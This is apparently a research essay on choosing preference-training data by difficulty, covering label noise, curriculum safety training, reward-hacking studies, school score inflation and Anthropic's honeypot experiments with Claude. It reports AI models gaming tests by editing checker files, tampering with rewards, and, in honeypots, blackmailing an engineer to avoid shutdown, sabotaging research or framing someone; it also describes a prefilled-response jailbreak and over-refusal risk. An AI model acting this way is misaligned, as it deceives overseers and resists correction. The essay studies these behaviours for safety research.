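The hardest pairs look different from those at the 60 percent mark. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answer is excited baby talk, full of giggles. One of the three hardest pairs has a yes-or-no question about World Cup tickets as its prompt. Its baby-talk answer is labelled better, and the rejected answer is a plain "Yes." Gao and colleagues call two of the three hardest pairs mislabelled. A model that has learned from the correct pairs to avoid baby talk will confidently prefer "Yes", which contradicts the label, so the pair's validation loss is very high.

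### Why wrongly ordered pairs get the largest weight

Each DPO update weights a pair by σ(−z). The table compares this weight with the reward variance in reinforcement learning, p(1 − p), substituting σ(z) for the pass rate p. A pass rate of one half is attractive in reinforcement learning because it maximizes this variance.

| Gap, z | Loss | DPO weight, σ(−z) | p(1 − p), with p = σ(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
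| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The values in the last two columns both decrease for pairs that the model orders correctly, but they diverge for pairs that it orders wrongly. In group relative policy optimization, a prompt that the model always fails has no effect, while in DPO, a pair that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin has nearly the largest possible weight.

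This gives a few wrong labels a large influence on training. Suppose 90 of 100 pairs have correct labels and a gap of 2, and the other 10 have wrong labels and a gap of −2. The wrong pairs hold 45 percent of the total weight. If the model becomes more confident and the gaps widen to 4 and −4, their share rises to 86 percent. These shares are only a rough guide to what the model learns, because the size of an update also depends on how strongly the gap responds to changes in the model's parameters.

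Qi and colleagues use the same weight to argue for small gaps. They assume that gaps are zero or positive in well-aligned data, which would make the weight largest at zero, where the scoring model is least certain. But their ranking uses the signed gap, so wrongly ordered pairs, which have negative gaps, come first. If a tenth or more of a data set has negative gaps, the selection will contain no pairs with small positive gaps.

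Their argument has another gap. A pair's weight depends on the model being trained, not the model that scored the pairs. All pairs start with the same weight, as *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) also points out, so a pair scored as hard gets more weight than others only if the model being trained is also slow to learn it.

### Attempts to reconcile the results

Pang and colleagues suggest that hard pairs are useful but that DPO is the wrong way to learn from them. The DPO loss depends only on how much the better answer's probability changes relative to the worse one's, so it falls even if the better answer becomes half as probable and the worse one a quarter as probable. Researchers call this drop in the better answer's probability likelihood displacement, and it seems most common when the two answers are alike.

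The paper's method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the easy pairs and then trains the model to imitate the better answer in the hardest 12 percent or so. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for ordinary DPO. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it did worse than ordinary DPO, winning 16.6 percent rather than 20.4 percent. Imitation worked only on a small share of the pairs, and extending it to about half of them lowered the length-controlled rate to 3.8 percent.

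MixDPO doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because it counts a pair as hard when the raters gave the two answers similar scores, whatever the model's own margin between them. Deng and colleagues found that the raters' margin and the model's margin correlate only weakly on UltraFeedback, so a pair can be obvious to the raters even if the model hasn't learned it.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, look for exactly those pairs. Their score is the absolute value of the reward model's margin minus the absolute value of the language model's implicit gap. In one of their examples, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 and the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. Keeping the signs would make the pair look very valuable, with a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the average. Ignoring them gives 0.7, below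 their score's average of about 1.3. The rule selects pairs with a gap near zero and avoids those with a strongly negative gap, so it is closer to ordinary difficulty matching than ranking by signed gap is.

The most direct evidence for a middle range comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. For each of 5,000 pairs, they estimated its influence, meaning how much training on it would reduce the loss on separate validation pairs. They then trained small models on the lowest, middle and highest thirds by influence. Training on the lowest third worsened results on test pairs. The highest third helped at first, but the test loss later rose again, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third gave steady improvement.

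Pairs with larger implicit gaps tended to have more influence, with a correlation of 0.67 in one model, so the harmful lowest third probably contained many of the hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues built a selection rule that needs less computation and drops pairs at both ends of the scale. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the 64 percent of pairs it kept won 87 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons with the starting model. Training on all the pairs gave 78 percent, and training on only the pairs it dropped gave 61 percent. These results support dropping the hardest pairs, as Selective DPO does, but suggest that it should drop some of the easiest too.

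*ξ-DPO* (2026) treats well-separated pairs differently depending on label quality. When pairs with small gaps have reliable labels, it down-weights more of the well-separated pairs. When some pairs are in the wrong order, it keeps more of the well-separated ones to compensate. Following this advice requires first knowing which labels are reliable.

### Hard items and faulty items

When few people pass an item, test developers check who passed before deciding whether to keep it. Strong candidates pass a hard but sound item more often than weak ones do, but if the answer key is wrong, they fail more often and the item's estimated discrimination is negative. *β³-IRT* (2019) reports the same pattern for machine-learning classifiers. Most items with negative discrimination had wrong labels, and there were no such items when the labels were clean.

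The same check works for preference pairs if many models act as test-takers and a model "passes" by choosing the answer that the label calls better. Three pairs could each have an average pass rate of 40 percent for quite different reasons:

| Pair | Weak models | Middling models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 15% | 30% | 75% |
| Wrong label | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| No clear difference | 40% | 40% | 40% |

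One model's loss or gap can't distinguish these cases. For the flat pattern, it also helps to have the same annotator judge the pair again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats answers that change as a sign that the annotator had no real preference, and recommends excluding those labels or giving them less weight.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied this kind of analysis to 114 models and about 21,000 benchmark items, most of them preference comparisons. They fitted each item's curve twice, once assuming a very strong model would always agree with the label and once assuming it never would. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. A strong language model checked the 200 most suspicious items and found wrong labels in 95 percent of them.

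In RewardBench, one of those benchmarks, the method flagged 13 percent of the analysed items in Chat and 10 percent in Chat-Hard, but 4 percent in Safety and under 1 percent in Reasoning. The safety gains from hard pairs were therefore measured with cleaner labels than the chat gains. In Reasoning, where the labels are cleanest, the hardest tenth did worse than the full data on all four data sets.

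Nobody seems to have applied this analysis to the disputed pairs, but the experiment would be simple to set up. A developer could take the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback, about 6,000 pairs, have a wide range of models choose between the answers, and sort the pairs by whether agreement with the label rises or falls with ability. The developer would then train models of several sizes on only the pairs where agreement rises, and separately on a random sample of the same size. If the pairs with rising agreement helped even small models, faulty labels would explain much of the harm from hard pairs. If they hurt a 3-billion-parameter model but helped a 14-billion-parameter one, the result would support the explanation based on capacity.

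The analysis needs enough models to estimate discrimination. With 57 models instead of 114, Land and Bikel still had a precision of 97 percent among the top 100 flagged items, but precision fell to 71 percent with seven models. The models also shouldn't have been trained on the labels they are used to check, which is hard to ensure for a set as popular as UltraFeedback. One reward model in the study matched 78 percent of the labels flagged as wrong on preference benchmarks, compared with 38 percent for comparable models, possibly because its training data overlapped with the benchmarks.

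Pairs about values raise a further problem. "Ability" in this analysis largely means agreeing with the labels on most other pairs. If most of those labels favour the more cautious answer, the most cautious models will have the highest estimated ability. When the cautious answer is an over-refusal and the label correctly prefers the other answer, these models will tend to disagree with the label, and the analysis will flag it as faulty. Land and Bikel treat flagged items as a queue for review, and a person would have to read both answers in such a pair before changing the label.

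## Safety training ordered from easy to hard

A trainer can leave hard preference pairs until last instead of discarding them. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tried this with DPO on pairs that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They checked whether the model also refused harmful requests unlike those in its training data, which directly tests whether a difficulty curriculum helps safety training generalize.

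### Scoring a pair from the model's own answer

Their method, Staged-Competence, starts by having the untrained model write one answer, ŷ, to each prompt. A small network called a sentence encoder turns this answer, the pair's safe answer y⁺ and its unsafe answer y⁻ into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts. The score is

m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe answer and 0.4 to the unsafe one, m is 0.3 and the pair counts as easy. With similarities of 0.3 and 0.8, m is −0.5 and the pair counts as hard.

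The score takes little compute but is probably noisy, because it uses a single randomly sampled answer and the encoder's output depends on topic and wording as well as safety. For example, a refusal to describe a poison, with reasons, may use many of the same words as a description of it.

Kumar and colleagues first cleaned their data by having GPT-4o-mini label each answer in 92,840 pairs from two public collections as safe or unsafe. In one collection, 82 percent of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had chosen the safer of two answers even when both were harmful. In the other, 87 percent of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had judged the answers on helpfulness. Only 10,931 pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

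Without this cleaning, the curriculum could have started with the worst labels. The starting models complied with most harmful requests, so a pair with compliance wrongly labelled as the better response would have matched the models' own answers and looked easy.

### Three stages and a growing pool

The trainer sorts the pairs by score and splits them into three equal buckets of roughly 2,500. The first stage uses the easiest bucket, the second the middle one and the third the hardest. Within each stage, the program draws pairs at random from a pool that starts with the easiest 1 percent of the bucket and grows. At step t of T, the pool contains approximately this share of the bucket:

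c = √(t/T)

A quarter of the way through a stage, the pool contains the easiest half of the bucket. Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019) devised this schedule for translation models in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, and it cut training time by up to 70 percent. They slowed the pool's growth over time because the program is less likely to draw any one example from a larger pool.

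The schedule also changes how often each pair appears in training. Let d be a pair's rank in the bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool when t/T reaches d², and its expected number of draws is 2(1 − d) times the average. The easiest pairs come up twice as often as average, while the hardest tenth of the bucket gets only 1 percent of all draws. Platanios and colleagues continued with ordinary training once the pool was full, but in Staged-Competence the pool fills up only at the last step of each stage.

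Between stages, the trainer replaces DPO's reference model with the current model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) explains why a fixed reference can stop training too early. Suppose the log-probability of the unsafe answer starts 60 above that of the safe one, and training narrows the difference to 20. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward gap is now 4 and the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.02, although the unsafe answer is still far more probable. If the current model becomes the reference, the gap returns to 0 and the weight to 0.5.

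Staged-Competence uses each pair in only one stage, so the reset matters for later pairs that earlier training has already affected indirectly. The reset also lets the model move further from where it started, because DPO then measures distance from the new reference.

### Better refusals on unfamiliar requests

Kumar and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the safety training. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to 73 to 94 percent of the requests on each benchmark. The researchers trained each model three times with each method.

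On held-out pairs from the same data, Staged-Competence did only slightly better than ordinary DPO. The share of pairs where the model assigned the safe answer a higher probability rose by 1.1 points for Llama, 2.7 for Qwen and 1.7 for Yi. The difference was much larger on three out-of-distribution benchmarks of harmful requests (AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI), where the average rate of harmful answers fell from 23.5 to 9.9 percent.

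The models also resisted adversarial attacks better, and the average success rate across five kinds of attack fell from 37.4 to 20.9 percent. One attack starts the model's answer with the first 20 tokens, or word pieces, of a harmful response and lets the model continue. This defeats a model that has learned only to open with a refusal. On Qwen, the attack's success rate fell from 60.0 to 23.5 percent. Staged-Competence also lowered the probability of unsafe text well beyond the opening words, and did so more than ordinary DPO.

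In harm categories that each supplied under 5 percent of training prompts, such as malware and fraud, the rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7 to 7.5 percent. In categories with more prompts, it fell from 16.5 to 4.4 percent. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the drop in percentage points was nearly twice as large in the categories with fewer prompts. But both rates fell by about three quarters, so the method worked about equally well in the two groups.

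### Separating order from reference updates

The experiment includes three simpler curricula. Sequential training goes through the pairs in a fixed order from easy to hard. Sqrt-Competence uses one growing pool for the whole data set. Curri-DPO uses three stages and updates the reference model between them, but shuffles the pairs within each stage. All use the same difficulty scores. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on the three benchmarks.

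| Method | Reference updates | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | No | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | No | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Sqrt-Competence | No | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Yes | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | Yes | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Sequential training is the cleanest test of order, because it keeps the reference fixed and doesn't favour some pairs over others. It lowered the average rate by about 4 points. The growing pool had a larger effect, lowering the rate by nearly 10 points compared with ordinary DPO when used without reference updates, and by about 9 when used within the stages of Curri-DPO. Adding stages and reference updates to the growing pool lowered the rate by a further 4 points. But most of the pool's advantage came from Qwen, and on Llama the pool did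 slightly worse than the fixed order.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a run with randomly filled buckets or with the hardest pairs first. Every method that updates the reference also trains from easy to hard, so the results don't separate the effect of the updates from the effect of the ordering. If random buckets did as well as sorted ones, the stages wouldn't need difficulty scores.

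Other work suggests that updating the reference model helps. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference during DPO without ordering the pairs by difficulty. This raised Llama-3's win rate on general chat benchmarks by up to 9.5 points over ordinary DPO.

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues introduced Curri-DPO in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (2024) and tested some of its parts separately. They made three pairs from four rated answers to each prompt, and treated the pair with the largest difference in ratings as the easiest. On a ten-point chat benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.91 with shuffled pairs, 6.94 with three ordered stages and a fixed reference model, and 7.43 when they also updated the reference model, so nearly all the gain came with the update.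 But when they instead measured difficulty by the model's own probabilities, the update lowered the score from 7.36 to 7.01, although it raised win rates on the other tests.

Pattnaik and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest pairs first. It scored 6.98 on the chat benchmark, compared with 7.05 for easy-first training and 7.00 for ordinary DPO. On a set of more complex instructions, its win rate was 70.6 percent, while easy-first training reached 76.1 percent. This is some evidence that the direction of the ordering matters, but only for helpfulness and only in one model.

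The growing pool should also be compared with one that grows in random order. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers and found that a growing pool of randomly ordered images worked as well as one that grew from easy to hard. Easy-to-hard order did help when training was short or many labels were wrong. In the safety experiment, the growing pool could have helped by showing some pairs often and others hardly at all. For Sqrt-Competence, this comes close to removing the hardest pairs.

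That can't be the whole explanation for Staged-Competence, which takes a third of its draws from the hardest third of the data, compared with 11 percent under Sqrt-Competence, and still did better. But within each bucket, it also rarely draws the hardest pairs. A pair at the start of the middle bucket comes up about twice as often as average, while a slightly easier one at the end of the first bucket hardly comes up at all.

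Evidence from reasoning tasks is mixed on whether ordering training by difficulty helps. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* included hard-first and mixed schedules, and none reliably beat random order. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), easy-first beat random order, hard-first did worst, and a schedule that adapted to the model did best.

### What the safety results leave open

Staged-Competence isn't adaptive, because Kumar and colleagues scored every pair once, using the model before training. Some of the pairs scored as hard may have become easy by the third stage, but the schedule doesn't adjust for this. Scoring the remaining pairs again before each stage would require only one new answer per prompt, so testing an adaptive version would take fairly little compute.

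Starting from models whose refusals had been removed also makes the benefit look larger than a developer should expect. When Kumar and colleagues used the original models, with their safety training intact, the average rate of harmful answers was 2.1 percent after ordinary DPO and 1.3 percent after Staged-Competence, with one run per combination. The method may still help with models that have had no safety training. But a trained model may keep much of what it learned about harmful requests after its refusals are removed, and DPO could then be restoring old behaviour more than teaching anything new.

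The gains varied by model on a different set of about 45,000 pairs, four times the size of the first. The share of harmful answers fell from 58.5 to 23.2 percent for Qwen, but only from 72.2 to 65.6 percent for Llama. Kumar and colleagues suspect that these pairs were noisier even after cleaning.

The only evidence on over-refusal comes from XSTest, where the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.3 percent on Llama, stayed at zero on Qwen and fell from 1.6 to 1.1 percent on Yi. A large rise in refusals of ordinary requests is therefore unlikely. But ordinary DPO also scored near zero, and a benchmark with harder examples of safe requests that look unsafe, such as OR-Bench-Hard, could show a difference that XSTest misses. Over-refusal is still a risk because the rejected answer in every training pair is unsafe, so no pair directly penalizes a needless refusal. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,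 fell slightly, by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

The same GPT-4o-mini judge selected the training pairs and graded the final answers, so the models may have learned its particular standard of safety. Its grades matched human labels on 93 percent of 200 answers. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it graded a harmful answer as safe, so the true rates of harmful answers are probably somewhat higher than reported.

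Even a perfectly measured improvement would be weak evidence that the model's values had changed. Every benchmark tested whether the model would refuse something harmful, although a simple classifier could tell the benchmark prompts from the training prompts almost perfectly. A broader habit of refusing requests that look dangerous would explain the results, and across models, refusal strictness is a separate trait from truthfulness. Evidence of changed values would have to come from tests where refusing is not an option, such as tests of whether a model admits that it failed at a task.

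### A graded series that spread a bad tendency

An earlier paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), studied how bad behaviour spreads by training language-model assistants in a sequence of environments that rewarded increasingly serious exploitation. Early environments allowed simple specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while missing its purpose. Later ones allowed the model to manipulate the reward itself. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, success at the early forms made later exploitation more likely. In some cases, models tampered with their reward without having trained on that behaviour.

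In both experiments, behaviour learned on easier cases carried over to cases the model hadn't trained on. Kumar and colleagues used labels that were mostly correct, while Denison and colleagues deliberately rewarded wrong answers. The escalation alone doesn't show that the order of the environments mattered, since the model might also have generalised from the same exploits rewarded in random order.

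Later work studied how reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task, spreads without a graded series of training tasks. According to the survey, Taylor and colleagues trained models on harmless-looking examples of reward hacking. The models then hacked in new environments and sometimes misbehaved in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that had learned to hack in a company's real coding environments later cooperated with malicious goals and took actions resembling sabotage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o that hack rewards with versions that don't, including on three tests of deception, and concludes that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour.

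*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that measures hacking exactly. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file with the code that tests the solution. Training rewards the model if the test passes. A second grade, which training never uses, records whether the expression is really correct.

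Only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2 percent, fewer than 200, were hacks. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but by the final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in more than 96 percent of answers. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning and never learned to hack.

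One experiment used 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks, to test whether the share of hacks mattered. Larger shares made hacking start earlier. One 3-billion-parameter model ended up hacking about 80 percent of the time whatever the share, while another reached 19 percent with the smallest share and about half with the larger ones. Hacking also spread to ordinary programming problems.

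Hard prompts are risky because o4-mini tended to cheat when it couldn't find a correct solution. Suppose a model hacks in 10 percent of its rollouts on both easy and hard problems. If it solves the easy ones honestly in 80 percent of rollouts and the hard ones in only 5 percent, hacks make up one in nine passing rollouts on the easy problems and two in three on the hard ones. Reinforcement learning rewards all passing rollouts equally, so moving to harder problems can strengthen hacking even if the model hacks no more often on them at first. If a model solves a problem honestly 5 percent of the time and hacks it 45 percent of the time, its pass rate is one half, so difficulty matching would select that problem.

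Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts the view that training tolerates many grading errors, with any hacking coming from the starting model, with the view that training amplifies hacking. Its experiments help to reconcile the two, because hacking rose as the same exploit worked on more prompts. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect, which suggests that learning carries over between prompts. Scattered grading errors may therefore do less harm than one mistake that a grader repeats on many prompts.

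Khalifa and colleagues could tell hacking from real progress because they had a second, exact grade that they didn't use in training. Most prompts about honesty or refusal have no such grade, so a trainer would need an audit test, which is a separate test that the model hasn't been prepared for.

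## Score gains and real gains in Kentucky schools and in Claude

School testing has a long record of such checks. An audit test covers roughly the same subject as the main test, but schools don't prepare for it and nothing depends on the result. Scores on both tests should rise if pupils have learned more, but main-test scores will rise much faster if teachers have mostly coached pupils for that test. Testers use the term "score inflation" for a rise in scores without a matching rise in what pupils know.

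Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, list score inflation, coaching, a narrowed curriculum and cheating among the side effects of judging schools by tests. They also stress that once a test has consequences, evidence of its accuracy from before then is not enough. The same caution applies to a safety benchmark that researchers calibrated before anyone trained a model on it.

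### Kentucky's two sets of scores

In 1992 Kentucky began testing pupils with the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). The state promised teachers money for better results (Education Week, 1998). Every school had to reach the same goal within 20 years, so the schools that started lowest had to improve fastest, as Linn (2001) explains in *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)*. Samples of Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which did not affect bonuses.

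In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared gains on KIRIS, Kentucky's state test, with gains on the national test. In fourth-grade reading, the average KIRIS score rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, enough to put an average pupil ahead of 77 percent of the original group. Scores on the national test did not rise. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests over four years, but the KIRIS gains were roughly four times as large.

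In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky teachers credited the early gains far more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. In 1995, a panel commissioned by state legislators found that the gains didn't match changes on other standardized tests, according to Education Week (1995). State officials agreed with 10 of the panel's 12 recommendations.

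Scores can become inflated without cheating. Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics, the state test always covers the same four, and pupils get half the questions right on every topic. Teachers then move lesson time to the four tested topics. Scores on those rise to 80 percent, and scores on the other six slip to 45. The state test shows a gain of 30 points, while an audit test covering all ten topics shows a gain of 9. The pupils have improved on the tested topics, but the gain on the state test is more than three times their gain in the subject as a whole.

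### Different content or inflated scores

The main reply to the Kentucky comparison is that the two tests cover different content. Kentucky's schools were supposed to teach Kentucky's curriculum, and a national test with different questions can't show whether they did. The education analyst Kevin Carey explained such gaps this way in a debate covered by Education Week (2008).

Koretz answered, also in Education Week (2008), that a test can match the curriculum perfectly and still give inflated scores if schools neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw from those scores. In the example above, all four tested topics belong in the curriculum, and so do the six that teachers neglected. KIRIS followed the state's standards, yet Koretz counts it among the most serious cases of inflation in the research literature. He says coaching depends on predictability, because teachers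 need some idea of what the next test will contain and what form its questions will take.

Koretz has also conceded part of the objection. In *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, Koretz and Hamilton (2003) accept that even meaningful gains may carry over only partly to a test with a different purpose. They consider a simple comparison of two tests useful only when the gap is very large. A more sensitive method would identify which parts of performance had improved and compare them with what users of the scores believe had improved.

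*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared trends in state and national test scores across the country from 2009 to 2024. State trends exceeded national ones by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, and score inflation and differences in test content could both have contributed. The gap in Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores was about 15 times as large. Kentucky was an extreme case from the first years of a new test, when theories of inflation predict the fastest rise. Still, a difference in content would have to be enormous to explain a gap that large.

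An audit test has errors of its own, and Linn points out that a gap between two tests doesn't prove the audit right. Audit results are noisy, and reardon and colleagues estimate that only about half of the variation between states in two-year national trends reflects real differences. The results also depend on who takes the test. Kentucky's national reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but the 1998 test left out a larger share of pupils. If 5 percent of pupils would average one standard deviation below the mean, leaving them out raises the average of the rest by 0.05 standard deviations, as much as the typical gap between state and national trends.

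Lauress Wise checked the 1998 result by using the excluded pupils' KIRIS scores to estimate how they would have done on the national test. This second round of research supported the gain as first reported, according to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999). Researchers can similarly bias a safety audit by dropping the answers that a grader can't score, because a model may give more of those on the prompts it handles worst.

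Despite these problems, researchers kept using the method. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) made the same comparison for Texas and raised serious questions about the gains there. A committee reviewed incentive programmes for the National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) and looked for results on tests without incentives attached, so that inflation wouldn't bias its conclusions.

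### Why good measuring tests are easy to coach for

Some of the features that make a test precise also make it predictable, as Neal (2013) argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*. Testers need anchor items to compare this year's pupils with last year's, so a new test often repeats a fifth or more of the previous year's questions. The standard advice is to make the anchors a miniature version of the whole test. This helps keep the scale fixed, but it also makes last year's test very useful for coaching pupils.

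Item response theory adds to the problem. Developers try out new items and keep those that fit the model, so they have good reason to write more questions in formats that fit well. Teachers can then drill pupils on those formats even if no question repeats.

Neal notes that coaching does less harm when a test only ranks people. If strong applicants learn test-taking tricks as easily as weak ones, GRE scores can still put them in the right order. But a test meant to make teachers teach well fails if it makes them coach. Similarly, a safety benchmark might still rank finished models correctly if every developer coached for it equally, but it would no longer show whether any model was safe enough to release.

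Neal proposes using two tests. One stays stable, has no consequences and measures achievement. The other determines rewards, avoids repeated questions and varies its format as much as possible. The second test only has to rank pupils on a given day, so it doesn't need a scale that stays fixed from year to year. In model training, this would mean rewarding the model on varied, unpredictable prompts and measuring it on fixed prompts kept out of training. Difficulty matching needs only current pass rates, so it can use prompts that have no long-term scale.

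### Training Claude on scenarios like the test

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published a comparison with much the same design. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in honeypots, which are staged situations in which a model can gain something by doing wrong. In the best-known one, a model working through a company's email finds messages showing that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept the shutdown. One of the other two honeypots lets the model sabotage research, and the other lets it frame someone for a crime.

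Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over the three scenarios. It finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data couldn't have included them.

The researchers first tried training on scenarios very similar to the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of new ones in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected answers, used a judge model to remove any in which the assistant acted unethically, and trained Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 of the rest. Misconduct fell only to 15 percent.

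Next, they improved the answers by generating them with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just passing up the opportunity to misbehave. With the best set of instructions, misconduct fell to about 3 percent. Nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1 percent.

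The third approach used very different prompts, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains what the decision depends on, and suggests ways to speed up the response while keeping people in charge of the riskiest steps. Claude isn't acting on its own in these conversations and has nothing to gain from bad advice.

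| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, well-behaved answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers that reason about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result on the honeypots with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result on the audit, a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on test-like scenarios lowered misconduct in the honeypots but not on the held-out measures, which is the same pattern as in the Kentucky reading scores.

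Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, none of which were trained on them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the models also differ in size and in many other parts of their training.

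The usual reply that the tests differ in content applies here too, since a broad assessment covers behaviour that the honeypots don't. Whether that is a good defence depends on what the developer wants to conclude. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick for getting around safeguards. But they used the honeypots as a sample of a much wider problem, so they wanted gains that extended beyond similar scenarios.

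Claude's case also bears on a dispute among testers over why school scores become inflated. *Source of Lake Wobegon* attributes the inflation to lax test security, not high stakes. Claude's gains failed to carry over even though its training scenarios were newly written and only resembled the test. The model may have learned to recognize the familiar type of scenario, or it may have learned a rule that was too narrow. Keeping the exact test items secret would not have prevented either problem.

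### What the rewritten answers contributed

To make the advice data, Claude drafted a prompt from part of its constitution (Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave) and then revised the prompt. It wrote an answer with extra instructions in the system prompt, then rewrote that answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues left out some of these steps to find out which ones mattered.

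Misconduct was 2 percent when the prompts weren't revised, within the margin of error of the full method. It was 19 percent when the final rewriting of the answers was skipped, hardly better than with no extra training. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewriting the answers. Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote this material itself, so the improvement didn't require a stronger model as teacher.

This result also makes it harder to compare advice with test-like scenarios. When both kinds of answers were produced with extra instructions but not rewritten, misconduct was 19 percent after training on the advice and about 3 percent after training on the test-like scenarios. There was ten times as much scenario data, but the comparison gives no reason to think that advice prompts are better in themselves. A fair test would also rewrite the answers to the test-like scenarios and use equal amounts of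 data. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that very good answers to prompts unlike the test can replace a much larger number of fairly good answers to prompts similar to it.

It is still remarkable that the advice worked at all. The safety curriculum in the previous section carried over from some harmful requests to others, and the right response to both was to refuse. Here, the model went from discussing other people's decisions to making its own, with software tools and a goal at stake.

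### What this means for difficulty matching

None of these experiments tested difficulty matching, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't select prompts by pass rate or compare prompts with different pass rates. The advice is called "difficult" because the user's problem is ethically hard, but Claude may still usually answer it well. Most of the experiments also trained the model to imitate written answers, so there were no groups of rollouts to compare. The researchers do report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

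The results do show that a pass rate can miss differences between passing answers that matter for training. One set of training data brought misconduct to 15 percent and another brought it to 3 percent, though a judge had removed every answer that took the bait from both. A grader that checks only whether the model took the bait would therefore give both sets a perfect score.

If a trainer used such a grader in reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization would get no training signal from a prompt once all eight rollouts avoided the bait, even if only one of them gave a good reason. A grader that also required good reasons might fail the other seven. The prompt's pass rate would then be 12.5 percent, and a filter would treat it as hard instead of mastered. For prompts about values, deciding what counts as a pass may matter more than choosing a target pass rate.

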